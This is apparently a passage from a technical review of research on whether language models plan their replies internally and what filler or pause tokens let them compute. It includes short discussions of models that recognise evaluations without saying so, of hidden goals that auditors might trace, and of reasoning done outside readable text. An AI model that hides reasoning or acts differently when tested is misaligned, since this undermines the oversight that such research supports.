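Hanna and Ameisen also traced how Qwen3 finds its rhyme. Near the end of the second line, some features signal that the line is about to end. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model picks up the rhyme sound. This fits Ma and Rui's result that Qwen3 keeps reading the rhyme word.

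Maar and colleagues extended their method to the end of a question. They chose pairs of answers that need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart", and steered at the question mark, the equivalent of position 11 in the France example. In all 23 models, steering towards "heart" made the model more likely to give that answer and to write "a" before it. The article comes before the answer, so this change is evidence of backward planning, although over a very short distance. Steering at the question mark could also have changed how the model interpreted the question.

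Jacopin found that the length of such steering vectors ranged from 4 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116 in Gemma 2 2B. Multiplying them all by 1.5 therefore disturbs some models much more than others, so comparisons between models need some care.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) first reported that Lindsey and colleagues' result held in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. A correction in July 2026 explains that the intervention worked at the last token of the prompt, not at the line break. The prompts stopped just before the rhyme, so an intervention at the last token could push the model directly towards a particular next word, which doesn't require a plan.

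In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin ended the prompt at the line break and injected a word there. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still rhymed with the original poem.

Jacopin also patched the line break in Gemma 2 2B, using pairs of poems that were identical up to the break except for the last word before it. Replacing the break's vector at every layer gave the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. This difference could easily be due to chance. The vectors at the two breaks differed (similarity 0.925), so the break held some information about the rhyme word, but the model did not use it to choose the rhyme.

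The patching result is stronger evidence than Jacopin's failure to find planning features at the break, because a patch transfers everything in the vector, while Jacopin's search could miss a more abstract plan. Jacopin selected features that directly promote rhyming words, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced features back from the word the model wrote.

Model size explains part of the disagreement, since none of Jacopin's models exceeded 2.6 billion parameters. It cannot explain all of it, because Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the line break and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B does. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma's architecture or its training explains why it differs.

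### Predicting a reply before its first token

In a chat, the assistant marker is in a similar position to the line break in a couplet. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the vectors from which models produce their first token. In models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probes beat chance at predicting six properties: the reply's length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story, the answer to a multiple-choice question that the model had to explain first, whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model's view of a statement would match the facts. The probes often worked on a second dataset too. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan part of their reply as soon as they have read the prompt.

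Probes could predict much of this from information about the prompt, even if the model has no plan. Hard mathematics problems take more steps and lead to more wrong answers, so a probe that detects difficulty will predict both. Researchers therefore need to compare the probes with simpler predictors.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that, on 444 programming tasks, a probe at the last prompt token predicted with an AUC of 0.88 whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.66. The AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes a wider search, with a separate probe for every layer and post-instruction position, and baselines that use the prompt's words or its length. If a probe beats these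 baselines, the vectors hold information that the baselines don't capture. That information could be an estimate of difficulty, which would also predict success, so the result doesn't show that the model has planned its answer.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models use the information that Dong and colleagues decoded. They repeated the story experiment and could again predict the animal fairly well in some models, including Llama 3 8B. They then replaced the last prompt token's vectors at every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept its original choice.

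This may be because the stories use lead-ins that would suit many animals, such as "a small, curious" before "fox", so the model has little reason to choose an animal early. But Hanna and Ameisen patched only the last post-instruction token, so the others could still have supplied the original animal.

Evidence about length is also mixed. *LARFT* (2026) reports that the final length can be predicted at the first generated token, mainly from around layer 10 onwards. That token comes after the turn boundary and already shows how the reply begins. In models that write out their reasoning, *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds vectors that predict the number of reasoning tokens in advance. Adding these vectors changes the score of the end-of-reasoning token much more than the scores of other tokens. This is causal evidence, but a general tendency to stop earlier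 or later would have the same effect, even if the model represented no target length.

Deciding to use a tool is closer to planning an action. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), linear probes predicted, before a model had written any visible reasoning, whether it would call a tool. Steering along the probe direction reversed some decisions, while steering along a direction from an unrelated yes-or-no task reversed none. The steered models often wrote more reasoning, which resisted or justified the new decision. The decision signal can therefore shape the reasoning that appears to lead to the decision. Showing that the signal is located at the turn boundary would require patching only the tokens there and recomputing the later activations.

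Some properties are much harder to predict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) concerns models that recognise a test without saying so. Its probes predicted whether a model would later emit a particular marker, and they worked best at the assistant header. Even there, the best probe had a median AUC of only 0.66 across four benchmarks, and its result was compatible with chance on two of them. Another probe scored 0.93 on one benchmark and below 0.5 on another, so an auditor who had used only the first would have badly overestimated how well the marker can be predicted from the header.

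### How far a rhyme is from a course of action

The couplet experiments involve a very limited kind of plan. The prompt asks for a rhyme, the first line determines its sound, and the model has to reach it within one short line. These experiments don't test whether a model can plan a course of action, which would require it to choose a goal, put several steps in order and adjust them as it received new information, possibly across many replies and tool results.

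A plan could persist in the KV cache at an earlier turn boundary, but the evidence does not show that a model forms such a plan there and follows it over many steps.

Planning in one task is also a poor guide to planning in another. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that account for much of the effect of rhyme steering, but the heads that move rhyme information contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that Qwen3 14B planned for "an accountant" but showed little backward planning in couplets. They think models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the cases that are common and matter most for prediction.

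There are also reasons to expect more planning in other models. Both kinds of planning increased with size in Qwen3, although forward planning developed sooner. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that ordinary pretraining may weaken the pressure to plan. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant" next. In reinforcement learning on its own output, a model must continue from the tokens it generated, which could reward planning more strongly. The results from Claude 3.5 Haiku and these open models therefore don't set an upper limit on how much newer models plan.

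The patching procedure could be extended to actions. An auditor would need two conversations that differ only in one detail, which leads the model to take different actions much later. The auditor would patch all the post-instruction tokens together, then check whether the later action changed and whether the steps before it changed to match. A hidden goal may never produce a single revealing word, as "rabbit" was, to trace back from. For such cases, Hanna and Ameisen propose finding a direction in the model's activations that represents the action and tracing back from that.

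## What pause tokens and other empty tokens can compute

Some researchers put filler tokens, such as dots, between the question and the answer. Others train the model with a pause token, a special token whose only purpose is to delay the answer. In both cases, the model processes more positions before it answers, so it does more computation. But the extra computation all runs in parallel, which limits the tasks it can help with.

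### Why empty tokens add width but not depth

Within one pass, information can move up through the layers and across to later tokens, but never back down to a lower layer. Let $d_i^{(l)}$ be the number of layers in the longest chain of dependent steps leading to the vector $x_i^{(l)}$. The starting vectors come straight from a table, so $d_i^{(1)} = 0$. Each layer then adds one step to the longest chain among its inputs:

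$$d_i^{(l+1)} = 1 + \max_{j \le i} d_j^{(l)}$$

After 60 layers, the longest chain has 60 steps at every position, whether the prompt has 16 tokens or 16,000.

If a 60-layer model gets 100 filler tokens, it computes 100 × 60 = 6,000 more cells. This adds width, since the 100 positions could test 100 possible answers at once. It doesn't add depth, because no other cell can use a result that first appears at layer 60, so the longest chain of dependent steps is still 60.

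Written reasoning adds depth because the model turns the final vector at one position into a word, which enters the first layer at the next position. In the notation above, $d_{i+1}^{(1)} = d_i^{(61)}$, so each written token can add 60 steps.

| What comes between the question and the answer | Extra cells | Longest possible chain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60 |
| 100 filler tokens in the prompt | 6,000 | 60 |
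| 100 fixed filler tokens that the model writes | 6,000 | 60 |
| 100 written reasoning tokens | 6,000 | about 6,000 |
| 100 vectors fed back without becoming words | 6,000 | about 6,000 |

The third row is correct even when the model writes its own dots and so runs through all 60 layers 100 times in a row. The next token is a dot whatever the last pass computed, so nothing from the top layer gets back to the bottom. The KV cache doesn't send information back to lower layers either, because later tokens can read layer 40's cached values only at layer 40. If a user typed the same 100 dots, the model would compute the same vectors in a single pass.

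This changes when the model has a choice. If it can decide to write anything from 1 to 100 dots, the number of dots can carry up to $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) introduces abstract tokens, which are not natural language, for reasoning. A model that chooses among such tokens can pass on results as it would with words, even though a reader cannot understand the tokens.

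Counting layers is a simplification, because a layer contains many smaller operations. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count individual additions, multiplications and similar steps instead. Their "opaque serial depth" is the longest computation a model can do between points that a person can read. For Gemma 3 27B and a text of $T$ tokens, they calculate that it is at most

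$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

The second term comes from attention, which sums contributions from $T$ positions. Adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on until one remains, takes about $\log_2 T$ rounds. Appending 100 filler tokens to a 100-token prompt therefore raises the limit by 20 steps, or less than 0.2%.

The same calculation gives very different results for some other designs. In a continuous latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final vector back in without turning it into a word, and the limit grows in proportion to the number of times it does this (last row of the table). If a model can also store unreadable vectors in a memory that persists between queries, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no limit in terms of its layers and tokens.

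### Pause tokens in training

In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that language models can use the extra width. They trained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, with pause tokens inserted at random places to make up 10% of each sequence. They did not train the models to predict the pause token, since it was only there to add positions. They then fine-tuned the models on each of nine tasks, with 10 or 50 pause tokens after every question, and ignored the output until the last pause token. All copies of the token share one learned vector of 1,024 numbers, so it added very few parameters.

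The larger model beat an ordinarily trained one on eight of the nine tasks. It gained 18 percentage points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, and 8 points on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. This pattern fits the width argument, because finding a phrase means comparing many places at once, while a mathematics problem often needs one result before the next. But a model that solves only 7.5% of the problems may be too weak to improve much with any method.

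When Goyal and colleagues pretrained a model with pauses but left them out afterwards, they saw clear gains on only two tasks. Most of the improvement from pause tokens therefore came from computation at those tokens while the model was answering, rather than from better general training. Adding 10 or 50 periods to an ordinary model's input gave no improvement.

A model that first saw the pause token at fine-tuning improved on about five tasks, by smaller amounts, and did worse on GSM8K. Goyal and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining biases a model towards quick computation. An ordinary model has also never practised storing partial results at a pause token or retrieving them, and a small fine-tuning dataset may not be enough to teach it both skills.

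More pauses did not always help. On GSM8K, 10 pauses worked best, and with 50 the accuracy fell to that of the ordinary model. Models trained with pauses also did worse than ordinary ones when Goyal and colleagues removed every pause at test time. As with the begin-of-text marker, part of the drop comes from removing something the model had learned to expect, so the fair comparison is with a separate model trained without pauses.

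### 3SUM and the dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, looked for a task where dots could replace written reasoning entirely. They chose 3SUM, which asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero, with each digit added separately and only the last digit of each sum kept. For example, take the list

01, 10, 73, 27

The answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10 (1 + 7 + 2), as do the second digits (0 + 3 + 7), and 10 counts as 0.

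A parallel solution starts by adding every pair, which gives 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90. The sums don't depend on each other, so six dots could each compute one in the same layer. In the next layer, each dot checks whether a third item would bring its sum to 00, as 27 would for the dot with 83. The answer token then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot. A list of 12 items has 66 pairs and 220 triples, but the procedure needs no more layers than for four items.

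Pfau and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter, 4-layer Llama model from scratch on 10 million examples using three-digit items. With lists of 6 items, it could learn the task with or without dots. The gap in accuracy between the two versions grew with list length. At 12 items, the model was right 100% of the time with dots and 66% without, and they describe the latter as close to random. The version without dots had five times as many training steps.

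"Let's Think Dot by Dot" tested whether the dots held useful results by freezing most of a trained model and retraining only its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with more dots, reaching 98% with about 60% of them. On a simpler version of the task that the model could solve without dots, 2% of them were enough. Extra positions seem to help only when the task is too large for the model to solve without them.

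The dots clearly made 3SUM learnable for a model of this size, but the experiment doesn't prove that such a model can't solve it without them. Pfau and colleagues cite an estimate that even a transformer with 10 million parameters might in principle handle lists of up to 10,000 items, though they consider the estimate unrealistic because it ignores how hard the solution is to learn.

The model also needed suitable training data to use the dots. In the successful runs, half of the examples had dots and half had written reasoning that listed the pair sums in a fixed order. When Pfau and colleagues trained only on examples with dots, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. They also tried more humanlike written reasoning, which checks one digit of a triple and continues only if that digit works. Later steps then depend on earlier results, so the model cannot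 compute them in parallel at the dots. In eight of nine runs with this reasoning, the model did not learn to use the dots, and in the ninth it barely used them.

In a second task, closer to ordinary use, the model had to count pairs that sum to zero, but a token at the end of the prompt specified how to decode the numbers. The model therefore couldn't decode the numbers at the earlier tokens that held them. Its accuracy was 78.7% when it answered immediately, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written reasoning. The same situation arises when a chat user pastes in a long document and then asks a question, because the model can use the question to process the document only at the tokens that follow the question.

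Larger models have benefited from filler, although Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of 2024 were unlikely to, since natural text rarely demonstrates parallel solutions. Brauer and colleagues found gains in large pretrained models without special training. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports gains on some tasks for Qwen3-235B, though smaller ones than from written reasoning.

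### What the theorems prove

Theorists describe the limit on width by comparing transformers with circuits, which pass bits through successive layers of simple gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input length, such as $n^3$. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Each gate can read any number of inputs, so a single majority gate can count across the whole text. TC0 includes multiplication and division of long numbers.

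Earlier work had shown that one pass through a transformer stays within TC0 if the number of digits in its calculations grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Pfau and colleagues explain that this still holds with filler, because extending a text from $n$ tokens to $n^2$ makes the circuit larger but adds no layers, and the circuit's size is still polynomial in $n$.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, settled a question that earlier work had left open. They proved that transformers with filler tokens can solve every problem in TC0, for a slightly idealised kind of attention. Any problem in TC0 can be expressed as a logical statement about positions, such as "for some $i$, $j$ and $k$, the three items sum to zero". With $k$ variables and $n$ positions, there are $n^k$ ways to fill in the variables, and the proof uses one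 filler token for each. The layers then evaluate the statement, starting with its innermost part. For 3SUM with 12 items, this general method would use $12^3 = 1{,}728$ tokens, far more than the pairwise shortcut.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that if every number in the model has a fixed number of digits, transformers can solve all the problems in AC0 with enough pause tokens but only some of them without any. AC0 is TC0 without majority gates. The cleanest version of this result allows different weights for each input length. When the number of digits grows with the logarithm of the input length, transformers with pause tokens match TC0, but London and Kanade could not prove that those without them are weaker, because a proof would have required progress on old open problems about circuits.

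London and Kanade also tested two-layer models on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. A model that had to answer immediately did no better than guessing once strings reached 100 bits. Letting its tokens attend in both directions kept accuracy near perfect up to about 200 bits, and pause tokens with ordinary attention did better still. London and Kanade think the causal mask is part of the problem, because it lets only the last token of the string read the whole string. Pause tokens come after the string, so each of them can read all of it. As in the 3SUM experiments, the model needed help in training. No version learned the task when trained only on the final answer, so they also trained each pause token to report whether the string had at least a certain number of 1s.

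Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) showed in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that these results hold for different kinds of attention and for vectors of different lengths. The problems a padded transformer can solve depend instead on its numerical precision and number of layers. For example, repeating a block of layers more often as the input grows lets a transformer solve problems thought to lie outside TC0. Researchers do not yet know how much padding a given problem needs.

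The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they do not show that training will find them. They also concern inputs that grow without limit, so we cannot use them to predict whether 100 dots will help a particular model with a particular question.

### Which tasks split into parallel parts

Tasks divide well when many small computations can run independently and a simple operation combines the results. Examples include searching a contract for clauses that mention a deadline and finding two matching entries in a list. Multiplying two four-digit numbers also divides well because all 16 products of single digits can be computed at once, although adding them with the carries takes further steps.

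Other tasks need a chain that grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples are deciding whether two points in a network are connected and evaluating a logical expression with many nested brackets. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add planning a series of actions with uncertain outcomes. All of these lie outside TC0 only if certain widely believed conjectures are true.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests a task of this kind. The model reads a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, each from a set of 60, and has to give their combined effect. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each step were always right, even with 128 rearrangements. With filler in place of the written results, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%).

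Those models had learned to rely on their written results, so models trained to answer without written results are a better guide to what a single pass can do. With 2 layers, these models could follow about 8 elements, with 4 layers about 30, and with 8 layers about 110. They can follow more elements than they have layers, probably because shuffles can be combined in groups. Combining 1,024 shuffles one after another takes 1,023 steps, but combining neighbours in pairs, then pairs of pairs, takes only 10 rounds. The limit on a model is therefore the shortest chain of steps left after dividing the work as well as possible. Extra width can sometimes shorten that chain, if the model has learned how.

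The proof by He and colleagues applies however a model was trained, so it covers internalised reasoning, in which training teaches a model to skip the written steps and answer directly. Such a model may handle longer problems than before, but because it still answers in one pass, it must eventually fail on a task that needs an ever-longer chain.

Their tests on existing language models are weaker evidence for the depth limit. With written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time on sequences of four shuffles described in words. With filler or no reasoning, no Qwen3 model they tested exceeded 3%. Four shuffles should not exhaust the depth of a model this size, and the models did just as badly on a version that amounts to adding numbers, which is easy to split up. The models had probably never learned to do either task without written reasoning.

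Mathematics benchmarks mix both kinds of work. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, replacing the written reasoning with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points. They still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems, and the largest model solved the most. Nobody knows how many of the problems they no longer solved need a long chain of reasoning, and how many they could have solved in one pass with different training.

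Many everyday requests also mix parallel and serial work. A model asked to arrange a trip could compare 50 flights in parallel at empty tokens. If the hotel depends on the flight and the restaurant on the hotel, the model has to make those choices in order, but a chain that short could still fit within 60 layers. A plan with hundreds of steps, each depending on the outcome of the last, would not fit unless the model found a shortcut, and more empty tokens would not add depth.

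## Measuring whether filler tokens improve a model's answers

Uplift is the gain in accuracy when a model answers after filler tokens instead of immediately, with no written reasoning in either case. Researchers measure it to find out whether the extra positions improve the answers of existing models, most of which were trained on ordinary text.

### The uplift test

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a typical version of this experiment. The prompt starts with an instruction to give only a number, with no explanation. Ten worked examples follow, each with a problem, the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, and the correct answer. The prompt ends with the test problem, the same filler and the word "Answer:". The baseline prompt omits the filler from both the examples and the test problem, so the examples match the test format in both conditions.

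Some models write out their reasoning even when instructed not to. Where the provider allows it, the evaluator therefore prefills the reply by writing its first word ("Answer:") and letting the model continue from there. If prefilling isn't available, the evaluator has to check every reply for written reasoning.

The filler is the same for every problem, so it carries no information about any of them. Evaluators vary its type and length, and they have to be careful about length because the number of tokens can differ from the number of words. For example, counting to 100 takes about 200 tokens in most models.

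Both conditions should use the same problems, because most problems are either too easy or too hard for filler to matter. Suppose that of $N$ problems, the model solves $b$ only with filler and $c$ only without it. Then

$$\text{uplift} = \frac{b-c}{N}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{N}$$

With 907 problems, $b = 82$ and $c = 30$, the uplift is 5.7 percentage points and the standard error is 1.2 points. If the two conditions used different problems, the standard error would be about 2.3 points, and the same uplift would be much less convincing.

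The uplift can also understate how many answers change. When Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, filler corrected about 9% of the answers. The net gain was about 3 points, so filler must also have made many correct answers wrong.

### How the verdict changed

The first results were negative. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced commercial models' written reasoning with periods and found no benefit, according to Brauer and colleagues. If written reasoning had helped only by giving the models more positions to compute at, the periods should have helped too.

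Greenblatt tested newer models on 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school contests. The table shows accuracy for some of these models. The last column shows accuracy when the prompt had no filler but stated the problem five times.

| Model | No filler | Counting to 300 | Problem stated five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |
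| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% | 30.4% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |

The older OpenAI models gained nothing, in line with the 2023 results, while Opus 4.5 gained about 6 points. In a paired test, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was about 4 in 10 million. Rows of dots and 300 words of lorem ipsum worked about as well as counting for Opus 4.5. Its accuracy rose smoothly to 51.5% as the count increased to 1,000, then fell to 50.2% at 3,000.

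Repeating the problem helps some models that gain little from filler, such as Qwen3-235B. Repeats aren't strictly filler, because they contain the question. They may help because the causal mask stops the opening words of the first copy from attending to the rest of the problem, while every word in the second copy can attend to all of the first. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the earliest model with a measurable gain from repeats (19.2% to 21.9%), so researchers overlooked the effect for well over a year. Greenblatt had no filler results for that model.

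Greenblatt also generated arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations. Counting to 100 as filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 46.8% to 58.7% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 53.2% to 31.8%, even though repeating the problem raised Gemini's score to 68.3%. The drop may be weak evidence about Gemini's ability, because Google doesn't let users switch off its reasoning and Greenblatt counted any reply that contained reasoning as wrong. Filler could have lowered the score by making such replies more common.

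The competition problems also involve a lot of arithmetic, so these results don't show whether filler helps with anything else. Greenblatt's next study, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), used questions that chain facts together, such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death?" The model has to retrieve the age, 86, and then the element, radon. Counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17% to 31% on two-step questions, but only from 5% to 7% on three-step questions.

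Greenblatt estimates a little under a 10% chance that unreported reasoning greatly inflated the Gemini 3 Pro scores. This concern doesn't apply to the Opus 4 result. Filler tokens add no depth, but a chain of two or three facts may already fit within a model's layers, and more positions may give the model more chances to complete it. No model did much better than chance with four steps.

Brauer and colleagues found gains in open-weight models too. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on problems that required adding a number to one retrieved fact, and from 31% to 61% on short systems of equations. Moonshot's Kimi K2 rose from 18% to 36% on the equations. The equations contain every number the model needs, so filler can help even when the model has no facts to retrieve.

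### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda compared 17 kinds of filler, including counting, prime numbers, digits of pi, animal names, colours, dots and random tokens. They adjusted the number of words so that each kind used about the same number of tokens. They used three tasks with 1,000 problems each: multiplying two four-digit numbers, nested arithmetic like Greenblatt's, and counting the variables in a piece of code.

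The comparison between models used ten worked examples and counting to 100. It excluded the variable-counting task because most models were already nearly perfect on it. Changes are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks models that do not allow prefilling.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Change | Multiplication, no filler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | +30.0 | 65.7% | +7.1 |
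| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | +3.0 | 33.2% | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | +0.1 | 98.5% | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | −0.6 | 92.0% | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | −2.9 | 99.3% | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
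| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | +0.2 | 31.5% | +4.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |

Most of these accuracies have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a change of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. The larger gains are less likely to be chance, and the arithmetic gain for Opus 4.5 nearly matches the one Greenblatt measured. None of the seven open-weight models clearly improved on arithmetic, though several did on multiplication.

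A null result applies only to the kind of filler and the task tested. Kimi K2.5 gained nothing on arithmetic, but Brauer and colleagues found that filler raised its score on systems of equations from 31% to 46%. Qwen3-235B gained nothing on either task when the filler was counting, but all 17 kinds of filler helped it on a separate task, counting variables.

### Why the 30-point gain is doubtful

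The result for Opus 4.6 is the largest in the table and also the least reliable. The model often wrote out its reasoning despite instructions not to, and without prefilling, Baherwani and colleagues could not stop it. They discarded those replies, which left problems that were easier than average, because a model is more likely to write out its reasoning on hard problems.

Suppose a model can immediately answer 500 of 1,000 problems correctly, and filler has no effect. If it writes out its reasoning on 600 of the harder problems and the evaluator discards those problems, it might get 320 of the other 400 right. Its measured accuracy would be 80% instead of 50%.

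Baherwani and colleagues tested Opus 4.5 with and without prefilling, which shows roughly how large this selection effect is. Without prefilling, the model wrote out its reasoning in 61% of its replies on the arithmetic task and scored 67.4% on the rest. With prefilling, it almost never wrote out its reasoning and scored 57.0%. Selection alone therefore added about 10 points, nearly half of the apparent gain over the 45.8% baseline.

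Opus 4.6 wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its replies when it had to write the counting filler itself. The published error margins imply that its arithmetic scores rest on roughly 400 problems without filler and only 80 with it. Some of the 30-point gain may be real, but how much is unknown. The 7-point gain on multiplication is more credible because its error margins imply that Baherwani and colleagues discarded few replies.

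### The reversal between zero and ten examples

The number of worked examples changed which kinds of filler helped Qwen3-235B. On multiplication, counting raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9% with no examples, but lowered it from 70.3% to 67.9% with ten. Random numbers and digits of pi lowered accuracy with no examples and raised it with ten. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 kinds lowered accuracy with no examples, while all 17 raised it with ten.

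If filler tokens helped only by giving the model more room to compute, the choice of words should not matter so much. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends jointly on the filler and the text before it. The best filler also differs between models, since counting worked best for Opus 4.5. An evaluator who tries only one kind of filler may therefore miss an uplift. Trying 17 kinds and reporting the best result will show some uplift by chance, so it is safer to pick the best kind on one set of problems and measure its uplift on another.

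### What patching and probing found

Baherwani and colleagues used the variable-counting task with ten examples to see where the benefit arises in Qwen3-235B. They compared animal names as filler, which helped a lot, with Fibonacci numbers, which helped little. They patched the residual stream at the filler positions from an animal run into a Fibonacci run, one layer at a time, and measured recovery, the share of the accuracy gap that the patch closed.

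In the 94-layer model, recovery was 0.95 at layer 0, peaked at 1.14 at layer 30, fell to 0.54 at layer 50 and was slightly negative from layer 70 onwards. The layer 0 result is nearly automatic, as with other patches at the very start, so the decline after layer 30 is more informative. By layer 70, later positions have apparently already received the information they use from the filler, so changing the filler no longer helps.

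Patching a single position recovered almost nothing, so the benefit is spread over the filler. The order of the filler also matters. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by 50 of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the benefit, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone.

At layer 75, probes on the average vector across the filler predicted the correct answer 70.0% of the time with animal names and 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers. Without filler, a probe reached 56.0%, and guessing would give 20%. Probes can decode more information about the answer with the filler that helps more, but they don't show that the model uses it. The patches compare one filler with another, so they explain why animal names work better than Fibonacci numbers but not why filler helps at all.

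### Training did not create a lasting benefit

Baherwani and colleagues also tried to teach Qwen3-235B to use filler. In one experiment, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and let the model choose its own filler. On multiplication, it settled on colours, fruits and the radio alphabet ("alpha", "bravo") after about 30 training steps. In another run, accuracy with no filler and no examples rose from 42.0% to 66.5%.

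The training made the model better at multiplication but not at using filler. On 10,000 test problems after training, it scored 73.2% without filler, 73.6% with random numbers supplied and 73.3% when it wrote the random numbers itself. These differences are well within what chance would produce.

Fine-tuning the model to imitate filler sequences from Opus 4.5 also improved its answers, but again the improvement was no larger with filler than without. Baherwani and colleagues had reason to expect this, because the useful computation in Opus 4.5 takes place in its activations and another model can't learn it from the numbers Opus writes. Both failures fit the earlier experiments, in which small models learned to use dots only with suitable training data. However, both concern a single model, and a different method might still work.

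### Whether filler only changes how the model reads the prompt

Models are sensitive to wording, so filler might act as a cue. A prompt that promises extra space to process the problem could make the model treat the question as one that needs care. Greenblatt tested this by changing the text around the filler in the competition problems given to Opus 4.5.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
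| Filler, described as extra space to process the problem | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as a distraction | 51.1% |
| The promise of filler, but no filler | 45.8% |

The explanation made almost no difference, and the promise alone was not enough. Baherwani and colleagues likewise found that removing the hint about filler did not change the model's multiplication score.

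The filler tokens themselves could still act as a cue, regardless of what the prompt says about them. If so, they should work just as well before the question, where the causal mask prevents computation at their positions from using the question. In Opus 4.5, repeating the word "pause" after the question raised multiplication accuracy by 8.9 points, but placing the same words before it raised accuracy by only 1.6 points. On arithmetic, accuracy rose by 6.7 points with the words after the question and fell by 1.6 points with them before it. Brauer and colleagues also found no improvement on their tasks from filler placed before the question.

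This is good evidence against a general cue, but tokens between the question and the answer could help without processing the question. For instance, they move the two further apart and give attention heads other places to attend to. Baherwani and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-235B by changing the attention mask so that the filler tokens could attend only to one another, which meant nothing computed at them could depend on the question. With no examples, multiplication accuracy was 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with ordinary filler and 60.7% with the masked filler.

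Almost the whole gain remained, so in this case it can't come from the model working on the question at the filler tokens. With ten examples and random numbers as filler, blocking only the question also left the gain intact. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler changes positions or redistributes attention. They also cite Shi and colleagues, who attribute such gains to shifts in MLP activations.

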